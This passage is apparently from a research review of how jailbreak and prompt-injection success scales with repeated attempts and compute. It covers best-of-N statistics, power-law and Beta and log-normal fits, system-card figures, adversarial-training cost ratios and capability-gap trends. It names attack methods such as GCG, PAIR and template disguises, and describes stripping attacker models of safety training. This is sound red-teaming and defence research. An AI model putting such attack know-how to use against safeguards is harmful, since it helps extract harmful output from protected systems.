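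Comparisons between attacks also depend on N. In one test by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that rewrites requests had a 64% success rate with up to 25 replies, while one that uses fictional scenarios had a 32% success rate with one reply. When both could use up to five replies, the rewriting attack had a 16% success rate and the fictional-scenario attack had 66%. The change also gave the rewriting attack fewer starting points for its search, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

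### When N attempts are really one

Researchers often record a fixed number of attempts and calculate the success rate for smaller numbers from the record. If two of 100 attempts on a request succeeded, a random ten of them contain at least one success with probability

1 − (90 × 89)/(100 × 99) ≈ 19%.

ASR@10 is the average of this probability over all requests. It can be computed from any list of outcomes, but it describes an attacker's chances only if the recorded attempts differ.

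In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) discovered that one of their attacks was effectively making one attempt instead of 100. It sent the same prompt 100 times to a model at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, so the replies differed only through small irregularities in how the computer grouped its work. Every stored reply was genuine, and reading them would not have exposed the fault. Zhang and colleagues set the temperature to 1 and reran all the experiments.

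They recommend counting the distinct replies to each request and dividing by N. After the correction, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00 in their main experiments. A low ratio can be harmless, since a filter that blocks every attempt returns the same refusal each time. The attempts may also not be independent even when the ratio is high, because a model can word the same refusal in 100 ways.

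Zhang and colleagues also showed why the average success rate over all attempts can be misleading. They made 100 attempts at each of 100 requests to Gemma-2-9B, a small open model. A defence that asks the model to assess each request before answering stopped 99.8% of attempts, while a separate classifier stopped 95.6%. Yet the attacker succeeded at least once on 12 requests against the first defence and on 10 against the second. The first defence let fewer attempts through, but they were spread over more requests, which helps a persistent attacker who needs only one success per request.

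### Success rates on current models

Most of the multi-attempt results that developers have published for recent models concern prompt injection, not jailbreaks. These results show how success increases with repeated attempts, but they can't be compared directly with the jailbreak rates of 2024.

Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, still succeeded much more often with repeated attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks in a test by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Rates for rival models went as high as 92%.

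Ten months later, the rates were much lower on a newer Gray Swan benchmark, which uses 1,804 attacks from public competitions in 37 scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives these figures:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

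The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test.

For the three models in the table and for Opus 4.5, attackers succeeded roughly seven to nine times as often with ten attempts as with one. Success rates have fallen, but making ten attempts instead of one still multiplies the attacker's chances by about as much as before.

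These rates also depend on how recent the attacks are. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on an earlier version of the benchmark. The rate was 4.8% after Gray Swan added 670 attacks and nine scenarios. The test conditions also changed, because a safety classifier could now pass some requests to an older model.

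A fixed set of attacks is also easier to resist than an attacker who adapts. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and then gave it 200 attempts at each of them. The table shows Anthropic's results for the strongest version of this attacker, with and without detectors that inspect text before the model acts on it. All three models used extended reasoning.

| Model | Detectors | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
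|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | off | 56.9% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | on | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | off | 90.9% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | on | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | off | 19.5% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | on | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |

For Fable 5.1, the detectors cut the success rate per attempt by more than three quarters, but they reduced by only two the number of scenarios in which an attacker with 200 tries succeeded. Anthropic considers this test deliberately generous to the attacker, since real attackers don't know the exact target and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Every success against Fable 5.1 came from a request that a safety classifier had passed to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

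Progress is clearer when the model operates a computer through its graphical interface. VentureBeat reports that, without extra safeguards, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Against Fable 5.1 in September, an adaptive attacker succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts, though each success was in a different one of the 14 scenarios.

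Some published figures don't show how success grows with repeated attempts. Anthropic tested its browser agents against an attacker that had 100 attempts per environment, but reported the share of all attempts that succeeded. With improved safeguards, the rate for Opus 4.5 was 1.4%. This could mean that the attacker succeeded about once in nearly every environment, or many times in one or two. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.5 gives a single score for prompt injection, while Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.8 gives rates for up to 200 attempts.

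Recent evidence on jailbreaks comes from other kinds of tests. Gray Swan's automated attacker tried to get useful information from Fable 5.1 on 100 harmful queries and 100 dual-use queries. It succeeded on two, both dual-use. Two other firms together sent more than 13,000 cybersecurity requests without getting a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Fixed-template disguises, such as ciphers and role-play, succeeded at most 0.2% of the time over roughly 50,000 attempts. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from an attacker model that rewrote its prompt after each refusal. It drew 1,620 harmful replies from Opus 4.8 and 702 from Fable 5, usually within one or two rewrites, and further rewrites added little. By contrast, going from 100 random attempts to 10,000 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 nearly doubled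 the success rate.

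## Why would repeated attempts follow a power law?

If every attempt at a request has the same independent chance of success, the chance that all of them fail shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Hughes and colleagues measured a slower decline. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains this by the differences between requests. The failure rate on each request falls exponentially, but some requests are so much harder than others that the average over a test set falls slowly.

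### An average of exponentials

Suppose request i succeeds with probability pᵢ on each independent attempt. It survives N attempts with probability (1 − pᵢ)^N. The failure rate of the attack on a test set of K requests, which is 1 − ASR@N, is the average of these:

1 − ASR@N = (1/K) · [(1 − p₁)^N + … + (1 − p_K)^N].

If every pᵢ is 1%, the failure rate is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. Now suppose the test set has four groups of equal size, with success probabilities of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

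| Attempts | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 81% |
| 100 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 32% |
| 10,000 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 0.001% |

Each tenfold increase in attempts lets the attacker succeed on roughly one more group, so the failure rate drops by about 25 percentage points each time. Once the attacker succeeds on the hardest group, the failure rate falls rapidly toward zero.

An attempt here means a new random variant of the request and a new reply. Suppose one variant in ten always works and the others never do, so p is 10%. At least one of ten new variants then works 65% of the time, but ten replies to a single random variant include a success only 10% of the time. Biroli proved that, on average, N replies to one variant never do better than one reply to each of N variants.

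Schaeffer and colleagues checked the explanation on the jailbreak data of Hughes and colleagues and on 128 mathematics problems, which a family of small language models had attempted 10,000 times each. The curves for individual requests and problems were exponential, while most of the averages followed a power law. The check is weaker for jailbreaks because attempts that stop at the first success provide little information about a request's curve.

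### Which spreads give a power law

N attempts almost always succeed on a request whose per-attempt success probability p is well above 1/N, and almost never when p is well below it. The failure rate after N attempts is therefore close to the share of requests with p below 1/N. If that share is proportional to (1/N)^b, the failure rate follows a power law with exponent b.

Schaeffer and colleagues made this exact. If the density of p near zero is C · p^(b−1), then for large N

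1 − ASR@N ≈ C · Γ(b) · N^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. They also proved the converse under mild conditions: a power law in N requires a density of this form near zero.

A power law requires the spread of p to reach down to zero. If p is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 10%, the failure rate after 1,000 attempts is about 1%. If the range starts at 1% instead, the failure rate is about one in two million.

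For the 2024 jailbreak data, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted exponents from 0.26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.49 for GPT-4o mini. An exponent below 1 means requests are concentrated near p = 0. With an exponent of b = 0.3, the share of requests with p below 0.01% is still half the share with p below 0.1%.

The attack's success rate against one model in that data, Llama 3 8B, improved faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the attack eventually succeeded on every request to this model, so there was no large group of very hard requests to slow the rise in the average success rate.

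Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures about why requests would be spread out in this way. One is that people who design test sets try to include a range of difficulties. The other is that researchers pay more attention to data that happen to form a tidy curve. If either is right, the exponent depends partly on the test set and may be different for the requests that real attackers make.

### The Beta model

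To forecast success rates, one needs a specific distribution for p. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, chose the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1). The parameter α controls how strongly requests pile up near zero, and β controls how quickly high values of p become rare. Statisticians often choose this distribution for unknown probabilities because it makes the algebra easy. For large N it gives

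1 − ASR@N ≈ Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) · N^(−α).

In one simulation, Feng and colleagues used α = 0.4 and β = 4. The average success probability is α/(α + β), or 9.1% per attempt, and the constant in front of N^(−α) is 1.69. The formula gives a success rate of about 73% within 100 attempts, 89% within 1,000 and 96% within 10,000. If every request had p = 9.1%, all of the first 100 attempts would fail for fewer than one request in 10,000.

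The average p is 9.1%, but some requests are much harder. About 30% of requests have p below 1%, 12% below 0.1%, and 5% below 0.01%. These shares are close to the failure rates at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, as expected from the 1/N rule of thumb.

An attacker needs 2^(1/α) times as many attempts to halve the failure rate, which is 5.7 times as many here. Reaching a 99% success rate takes about 370,000 attempts per request.

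### Two formulas that agree only near full success

The Beta model makes the failure rate a power law, whereas Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to −log(ASR). If F is the failure rate, then

−log(ASR) = −log(1 − F) = F + F²/2 + F³/3 + …

−log(ASR) and F are nearly equal when F is small. At F = 5%, −log(ASR) is 3% larger than F. At F = 50% it is 39% larger, and at F = 99% it is more than four times as large. Feng and colleagues therefore say that their law matches the earlier formula when the success rate is close to 1. The success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached only 78% after 10,000 attempts, so the match doesn't hold for most of that model's curve.

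Yet the measured curves looked straight from early on, and the worked example suggests how this can happen. The table uses the exact Beta formula, which differs slightly from the approximation at small N.

| Attempts | ASR | Failure rate | −log(ASR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 0.909 | 2.40 |
| 10 | 40.7% | 0.593 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 73.6% | 0.264 | 0.306 |
| 1,000 | 89.4% | 0.106 | 0.113 |
| 10,000 | 95.8% | 0.042 | 0.043 |

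Under a power law with exponent 0.4, the quantity would fall by a factor of 2.5 from each row to the next. The failure rate falls by a factor of only 1.5 between the first two rows, then by 2.2, and settles at 2.5 after that. The factors for −log(ASR) are 2.7, 2.9, 2.7 and 2.6, which would look like a straight line on most graphs. The failure rate falls too slowly at first to fit a power law, but taking −log(ASR) makes that part of the curve steeper. So a straight line in the coordinates Hughes and colleagues use doesn't show that the failure rate already follows a power law, and its slope can be somewhat steeper than the eventual exponent.

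### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng and colleagues tested their model on 159 HarmBench requests. They used every combination of three attacks, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges, 12 in all. One attack made random changes to the text, another used a language model trained to write adversarial suffixes, and the third used a reasoning model to rewrite requests.

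For each combination they made 100 attempts per request, counted the successes and found the values of α and β that best explained the counts. They then started from the measured ASR@100 and extrapolated:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@100) · (100/N)^α.

The forecasts of ASR@1000 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A baseline that used each request's observed success rate directly was off by 12.04 points.

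The baseline is weak because it assumes that any request with no success in 100 attempts will never succeed (p = 0). For example, when GPT-4.1-mini was attacked with random text changes, the actual ASR@1000 was 92.6% according to one judge, while the baseline predicted 77.2% and the Beta model predicted 89.4%. The Beta model uses the number of requests with one, two or three successes to estimate roughly how many of the requests with none could still succeed with more attempts.

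The model also explains why the ranking of attacks can depend on N. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes succeeded less often than the trained suffix writer on a single attempt, but overtook it by 15 attempts. An attack with a lower average success rate per attempt can succeed on more requests at large N if it leaves fewer of them with p close to 0.

The Beta forecast was too low in nine of the 12 combinations. The errors are mostly small, but underestimates are what one would expect if the exponent were still rising between 100 and 1,000 attempts.

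### When no request is completely safe

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, considered what happens if the spread of p stops short of zero. Let p_min be the lowest success probability, so that the safest requests survive one attempt with probability 1 − p_min. Suppose the share of requests whose survival probability is within a small fraction ε of this maximum is about c · ε^ν. They proved that, for large N,

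1 − ASR@N ≈ c · Γ(ν + 1) · (1 − p_min)^N · N^(−ν).

If p_min is 0, the factor (1 − p_min)^N equals 1 and the power law remains. If p_min is positive, this exponential factor eventually dominates.

Multiplying every request's chance of surviving an attempt by 0.999 in the Beta example gives even the safest requests p = 0.1%. The failure rate at 100 attempts falls only from 26% to 24%, so an experiment that stopped there would show little sign of the change. At 1,000 attempts the rate falls from 10.6% to 3.9%, and at 10,000 it falls from 4.2% to about two in a million. The attacker reaches 99% success after about 2,100 attempts instead of 370,000.

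To look for this effect, Halder and colleagues used two automated methods, GCG and AutoDAN, to generate adversarial text, added it to harmful requests, and sampled many replies. On instruction-tuned Llama and OLMo models, the success rate rose along a slow power law without the added text and much faster with it. According to the abstract of *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, the models ranged from 3 to 70 billion parameters, and the trends were stable across both methods and two test sets.

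The exponential stage didn't appear in every model. Under attack, the curve for Llama-3.2-3B departed clearly from a power law, while the curve for a model listed as GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to one. Halder and colleagues conclude that the shape depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training.

They also built an idealised model of text generation, based on the physics of disordered magnets, in which possible replies form clusters and some clusters are unsafe. Adversarial text pulls the model towards the unsafe clusters. If the pull is weak, some requests remain almost perfectly safe, which gives a power law, but a strong pull leaves no such requests and gives the exponential factor. The condition on p_min can therefore arise naturally in such a system, though real language models are much more complicated.

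### An exponent that keeps rising

Biroli disputes both the power law and the exponential stage. In Biroli's model, p is approximately log-normal, so −log(p), which Biroli calls a barrier, approximately follows a bell curve. Requests can be arbitrarily hard, but harder requests become rare faster than they would under any power law.

For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, Biroli fitted barriers with a mean of 4.40 and a standard deviation of 1.76. A typical request has p of about 1.2%, and a request two standard deviations harder has p of about 0.04%. The share of requests with p below 1/N is 45% at N = 100, 7.7% at 1,000 and 0.3% at 10,000. The first tenfold increase in attempts divides this share by about 6, and the next divides it by about 25. Under a power law, each tenfold increase would divide it by the same number.

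A test of the two models should therefore measure the local exponent, the slope of the failure rate at a given N on a log-log graph. Under a log-normal spread, the exponent keeps growing, eventually in proportion to log N. Under a Beta spread, it is about αN/(N + β), which also rises at first but levels off at α once N is much larger than β. A rising exponent at small N is therefore not evidence against the Beta model.

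Biroli ran the main experiments on the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, using 400 harmful requests from another collection, AdvBench. For each request, Biroli drew 100 random variants and sampled 300 replies to each. A separate run used 10,000 variants with one reply each. The table shows the local exponent in that longer run for the 7-billion-parameter model, with replies judged by the HarmBench classifier. It also shows the exponent under Biroli's fitted law and under a Beta curve chosen to match the first two measurements.

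| Attempts | Measured | Log-normal law | Beta curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 300 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 3,000 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.37 |

The measured exponent keeps rising long after the Beta curve flattens. No single request accounts for more than half of the failure rate in this range, so the rise can't be due to one unusually resistant request.

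The results are less clear with a more lenient judge, Granite Guardian, because the measurements fall between the predictions of a Beta and a log-normal model. The measured exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.74 at 1,000 and 0.89 at 3,000. A Beta curve matched to the early values would level off at about 0.6. A log-normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation that Biroli fitted under this judge implies an exponent of more than 0.9 at 1,000 attempts and more than 1.1 at 3,000.

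Biroli's law also gave better forecasts. Across the two models and three ways of judging the replies, its predictions of the failure rate between 100 and 10,000 attempts were off by an average factor of 1.04 to 1.23. The Beta model of Feng and colleagues, fitted to the same runs, was off by a factor of 1.25 to 1.94, and a simple power law by 1.4 to 20. The advantage over the Beta model doesn't come from having more parameters. Biroli's full law has five, but with one reply per variant its forecast depends almost entirely on the mean and spread of the barriers, and the Beta model also has two parameters.

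However, Biroli's forecasts required 30,000 replies per request (300 for each of 100 variants), three times as many as in the 10,000-attempt attack Biroli was predicting. Feng and colleagues used only 100 replies per request.

The evidence also comes from only five open models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and Biroli ran 10,000 attempts on only two of them. Most of these attacks added noise to a model's internal representation, which outside attackers can't do. A smaller test used misspellings and changed capitals, as in the attack of Hughes and colleagues. It gave the same general form with different numbers, but stopped at 100 variants. Biroli didn't test attacks that change a request's meaning, and excluded methods that refine a prompt step by step.

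### Small test sets and careless judges

Any finite test set eventually produces an exponential stage, as the four groups at the start of this section did. Once only the hardest of the K requests remains unbroken, the failure rate is about (1 − p_min)^N/K, where p_min is the chance that a single attempt succeeds on the hardest request that happens to be in the set. The exponential stage begins at roughly N = 1/p_min.

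Biroli found this pattern in the 3-billion-parameter model. With Granite as the judge, the failure rate followed the fitted law up to about 100 attempts and then departed from it, as the local exponent rose from about 2 to about 100. Biroli then recalculated the curve for random subsets of the requests. The break came later in larger subsets, as expected if the size of the test set causes it. If p had a true lower limit, the break would stay near the same N regardless of the number of requests.

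This weakens the evidence that the theorem's condition holds, but the theorem itself remains valid. Stronger attacks raise p for every request, including the hardest, so a finite test set runs out after fewer attempts. The same happens with weaker models. Halder and colleagues would therefore see the contrasts they report, between plain and attacked requests and between GPT-Turbo-4.5 and a 3-billion-parameter Llama, whether or not p has a true lower limit.

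The judge can also create a lower limit on p. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, every request appears to have p of at least 1%, and the measured curve turns exponential after about 100 attempts. Biroli checked for such errors by labelling 500 replies from the 3-billion-parameter model by hand, without seeing the judges' verdicts. Only 14% of the replies Granite flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for HarmBench. On the 20 hardest requests, just 2 of the 97 replies that only Granite had flagged were harmful. The break at about 100 attempts was therefore largely due to Granite's mistakes. These results are also a reason to trust the drift under the HarmBench judge more than the drift under Granite.

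### Data that would separate the accounts

Forecasting over a single factor of ten in attempts can't distinguish the Beta and log-normal models unless the test set is large. In the earlier Beta example, the failure rate is 26% at 100 attempts and 11% at 1,000. If the log-normal spread is chosen to match those two values, then at 10,000 attempts the Beta model leaves 4.2% of requests unbroken and the log-normal model about 3.1%. In a test set of 400 requests, that is 17 against 12, which could easily be chance. With 10,000 requests, it would be about 420 against 310, which is well beyond chance. Testing more requests would therefore help distinguish the models more than most refinements of the fitting method.

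Continuing after the first success would also help. Making all 10,000 attempts at every request would let an experimenter estimate each p separately, down to about one in 10,000, and see whether the number of requests falls as a power law or faster as p gets smaller. The 2024 data can't show this for most requests because the attempts stopped at the first success.

A natural way to test the exponential factor is to repeat Biroli's subset analysis with GCG and AutoDAN, the attacks under which Halder and colleagues saw it. If the break moves to larger N as the test set grows, the test set is causing it. If the break stays at the same N, and human readers agree that the successful replies to the hardest requests are harmful, then p has a lower limit under strong attack.

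The choice of model matters when extrapolating far beyond the data. In the example, the Beta and log-normal models agree at both 100 and 1,000 attempts, but reaching a 99% success rate takes about 370,000 attempts under the Beta model and about 55,000 under the log-normal model.

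## How do the costs of attack and defence compare in language models?

Researchers compare the attacker's effort with the defender's by converting both into floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications that a computer performs on decimal numbers, because counting attempts measures only the attacker's effort. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and running it takes about two. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs about 2.8 trillion operations to write a 200-token reply.

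### Measuring both sides in the same experiment

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured attack and defence in this unit. Six of their seven tasks were classification, where an attack has clearly succeeded if it turns a right answer into a wrong one. The models had to recognise spam, judge whether a film review was positive, pick the more helpful or the more harmless of two conversations, check whether two passwords matched, and say which of two words was longer. The seventh task tested whether chat models refused harmful questions.

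The classifiers came from two families of open models. Ten Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 models ranged from 0.5 billion to 14 billion. Each attack added a short string of tokens to the input:

- RandomToken tries ten random tokens at a time until something works or the budget runs out.
- GCG starts with ten arbitrary tokens. At each step it uses the model's internal gradients to find promising replacements, tests 128 of them and keeps the best.
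- BEAST builds a string of 25 tokens one at a time, keeping the seven best candidates at each step. It needs only the model's outputs.

Size alone did not reliably protect models. On film reviews, the GCG attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

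Extra computation helped the attacker much more predictably. If ρ is the success rate and C is the computation spent on each input, the results roughly followed

ρ/(1 − ρ) = K · C^a,

where K and a depend on the model, the task and the attack. If a is 0.5, an attacker who spends 100 times as much multiplies the odds of success by ten, for example from 10% to 53%. When success is rare, ρ grows as C^a, and when failure is rare, the failure rate shrinks as C^(−a). The formula therefore gives a power law at both ends.

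Howe and colleagues defended the models with adversarial training. In each round they attacked some of the training examples with GCG, added 200 attacked examples to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the original data. They increased the attack from 8 steps to 64 during training. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Accuracy on unaltered inputs usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation in total, because each round required more.

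### The exchange rate

Howe and colleagues then combined the two measurements to find how much computation per input GCG needed to reach a 2% attack success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. On a graph of the attacker's computation A against the defender's computation D, with logarithmic axes, a straight line with slope s means that A grows in proportion to D^s.

At a slope of 1, a defender who doubles their compute forces the attacker to double theirs too. Every measured slope was below 1, so attackers could keep up with less than twice as much compute. The slopes appear only as lines on graphs, without numbers, but a few possible values show how much the slope matters.

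| Slope | Rise in attack cost when defence spending doubles | Rise in defence spending that makes attacks ten times as costly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.75 | 1.7 times | 22 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 100 times |

A slope of 0.5 would match the quadratic gap in the theorems about guaranteed defences. Earlier results had looked better for the defender. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk on a previous version of the work, Gleave (2024) described the relation as proportional, which means a slope of about 1.

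Gleave also pointed out that the defender uses orders of magnitude more computation than the attacker in absolute terms. The graphs of Howe and colleagues cover adversarial training that uses between roughly 0.01% and 1% of the computation used to train a Pythia model originally. The attacks used around a millionth of the original training computation per input. Taking 0.1% and one millionth as round numbers, the defence uses as much computation as attacking 1,000 inputs. At a success rate of 2%, about 20 of those attacks would succeed.

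### Why larger models might favour the defender

Larger models took more computation to attack after the same amount of adversarial training, with both attack and adversarial training measured as shares of the computation used in the model's original training. Howe and colleagues argue that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more computation than defending it. Larger models could also learn from fewer attacked examples, and on most tasks their attackers gained less from each increase in computation.

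Larger models also coped better with an unfamiliar attack. After training against strings at the end of the input, they kept most of their robustness when the string appeared 90% of the way through, whereas small models improved slowly or stopped improving. But no model of any size reliably resisted strings at the beginning. Defenders also needed more compute to offset a given increase in the attacker's compute when training had not covered the attack, as is usual after release.

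The forecast requires a long extrapolation. The models had at most about 12 billion parameters, and the largest went through only five rounds of adversarial training. For any one model, a slope below 1 means that each further round worsens the compute ratio for the defender, so the forecast improvement has to come from larger models. A larger model may also attract more determined attackers because, as Gleave noted, it is more valuable to exploit. However, Howe and colleagues mention less compute-intensive ways of finding attacked examples inside the model's internal representations, which could improve the defender's slope without a larger model.

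### The cost of breaking half the requests

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much computation attackers need for jailbreaks. Its risk-compute curve shows what share of harmful requests have succeeded at each level of average computation per request. One useful point on the curve is the computation needed for half of the requests to succeed (50% risk).

The experiments covered ten models from three families, with at most ten queries per request. The three attacks were GCG; PAIR, which uses a second language model to rewrite the prompt after each reply; and a method that picks at random from eight fixed templates, such as role-play or an encoding that disguises the text. The table gives the computation needed to reach 50% risk, in trillions of operations, for five of the models.

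| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 174 | 34 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 400 | 39 | 23 |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion, after training on example conversations | not reached | not reached | 52 |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion, after all training stages | 504 | 72 | 26 |

All of these amounts of computation are small. A graphics processor that performs 100 trillion operations a second would do 400 trillion in four seconds. Later training can also undo earlier protection. The finished Tulu model took less computation to break than the intermediate one under all three attacks.

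Between the smallest and the largest Qwen2.5 model, the computation needed for an attack rose 20-fold for GCG but 2.8-fold for templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects against attacks that need a lot of computation but does little against those that need less. Part of this contrast arises because the totals include an 8-billion-parameter judge model that processes every reply. By their formula, judging a reply takes far more computation than the smallest model needs to write one, and this fixed amount hides much of the increase for attacks that need little computation. Without the judge, the computation for a single template query would rise 14-fold for replies of the same length, because the largest model is 14 times the size of the smallest.

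The contrast is similar but milder in the success rate within ten queries, which doesn't depend on this accounting. That rate fell from 99% to 73% for GCG and from 99% to 94% for templates.

An average across types of harm can also obscure the ones for which a model is easiest to attack. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with extra safety training, the computation the template attack needed to reach 50% risk varied about fivefold between types of harm. Harassment was among those that required the most computation, and cybercrime was among those that required the least. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that safety training data cover some harms much more thoroughly than others. The extra training also made the model more vulnerable to GCG, which never reached 50% risk on the original model but did so on the safety-trained one with 189 trillion operations.

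### Two curves for the same attack

Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, also measured jailbreaks in operations. They compared four kinds of attack and found that those that rewrite prompts usually achieved more per operation than those that optimise them step by step. Misinformation was typically easier to obtain than other harmful content. They described the growth of success with a saturating exponential, a curve of the form

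S = S_max · (1 − e^(−C/C₀)),

which rises quickly at first and then levels off at S_max.

This looks incompatible with a power law, under which the success rate keeps rising slowly. Changing the unit from attempts to operations doesn't explain the difference, because each attempt in a best-of-N attack takes about the same number of operations. Hughes and colleagues accordingly describe their own curve as a power law in computation.

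One way to reconcile the two is to separate individual requests from averages. The curve for a single request is a saturating exponential with a ceiling of 100%. Only the average over requests of very different difficulty follows a power law, so a test set of similarly difficult requests would give a curve close to an exponential.

A fitted ceiling can also result from measuring too few attempts. In the earlier Beta example, success reaches 40.7% after ten attempts. A saturating exponential with a ceiling of 48% and C₀ equal to 5.3 attempts stays within one percentage point of the Beta curve throughout the first ten attempts. At 100 attempts, however, the exponential predicts 48% and the Beta model 74%.

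Some attacks level off. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised GCG strings on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and used them against an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Success rose quickly and then stalled at about 15%, because further tuning on the small model stopped helping against the large one. An attack that keeps refining the same poor idea could stall in a similar way, whereas drawing fresh random variants keeps giving an attack new chances to succeed.

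### Attackers who upgrade

A more capable attacker can also achieve more with each operation. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. They used four attacks in which one model tries to persuade another, with up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. They first fine-tuned the attacking models on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove their safety training, so that these models would not refuse to take part.

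They measured capability by the score s on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and converted it to log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)). The capability gap δ is the attacker's log-odds minus the target's. For most targets the success rate followed an S-shaped curve in this gap, and the median trend was

ln(ASR/(1 − ASR)) = 1.73δ − 0.79.

A few invented scores show what the formula implies.

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted success rate |
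|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 31% |
| 60% | 85% | 4% |
| 85% | 85% | 31% |
| 85% | 60% | 82% |

An attacker who stays at 60% loses most of their success when the target improves to 85%, but regains it by upgrading to 85% as well. The last row is the most worrying for developers because it shows that an old model still in service becomes less protected when a better attacker becomes available, even though nobody has changed the model. Upgrading can also be cheap, since an attacker can download an open model that somebody else paid to train.

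Panfilov and colleagues treat a human tester as a fixed attacker with a score of 89.8% and predict that human jailbreaking will become steadily less effective. However, a person's ability to attack is not entirely fixed. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people reuse tricks that worked on earlier requests, and people can also use a stronger model to help them.

The test score is also only a rough measure of how well a model attacks or defends. Attackers' success correlated more closely with their scores on the social-science parts of the test than on the scientific and technical parts, which may mean that persuasion matters more than technical knowledge. Better attack methods succeeded more often at the same capability gap. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their scores predicted, so safety training can protect a model that is less capable than its attacker.

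### Who pays, and when

A developer runs adversarial training once and can spread the computation over every later query. If the training takes 10²⁴ operations and the model then answers a trillion queries, the defence averages 10¹² operations per query, less than a 7-billion-parameter model needs to write a 200-token reply.

Defences that run after the input arrives, such as extra reasoning, use compute on every query. An extra 1,000 tokens from a model with 100 billion parameters take 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, or 200 times as many as the training in this example. If one query in a million is hostile, the developer uses 2 × 10²⁰ operations on extra reasoning for each hostile query. Some of that reasoning also gives ordinary users better answers, so not all of it should be counted as compute for security.

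Attackers spend compute only on the targets they choose, and can sometimes use less by preparing the attack on a small model, as in the experiment with GCG strings. Howe and colleagues therefore compare the total compute used for adversarial training with the compute used to attack one input. This is the right comparison for a single attacker who needs one success, but a developer who faces thousands of attackers may be better served by counting the attackers' combined compute.

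When attackers can reach a model only through its public interface, the provider's computers run the model, and the attacker pays a fee or nothing. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, argue that such attacks should be compared by the number of calls to the target, because outsiders can't work out how many operations a closed model uses. These attackers can also run short of calls, because providers limit how many a user can make and may suspend accounts that repeatedly send harmful requests.

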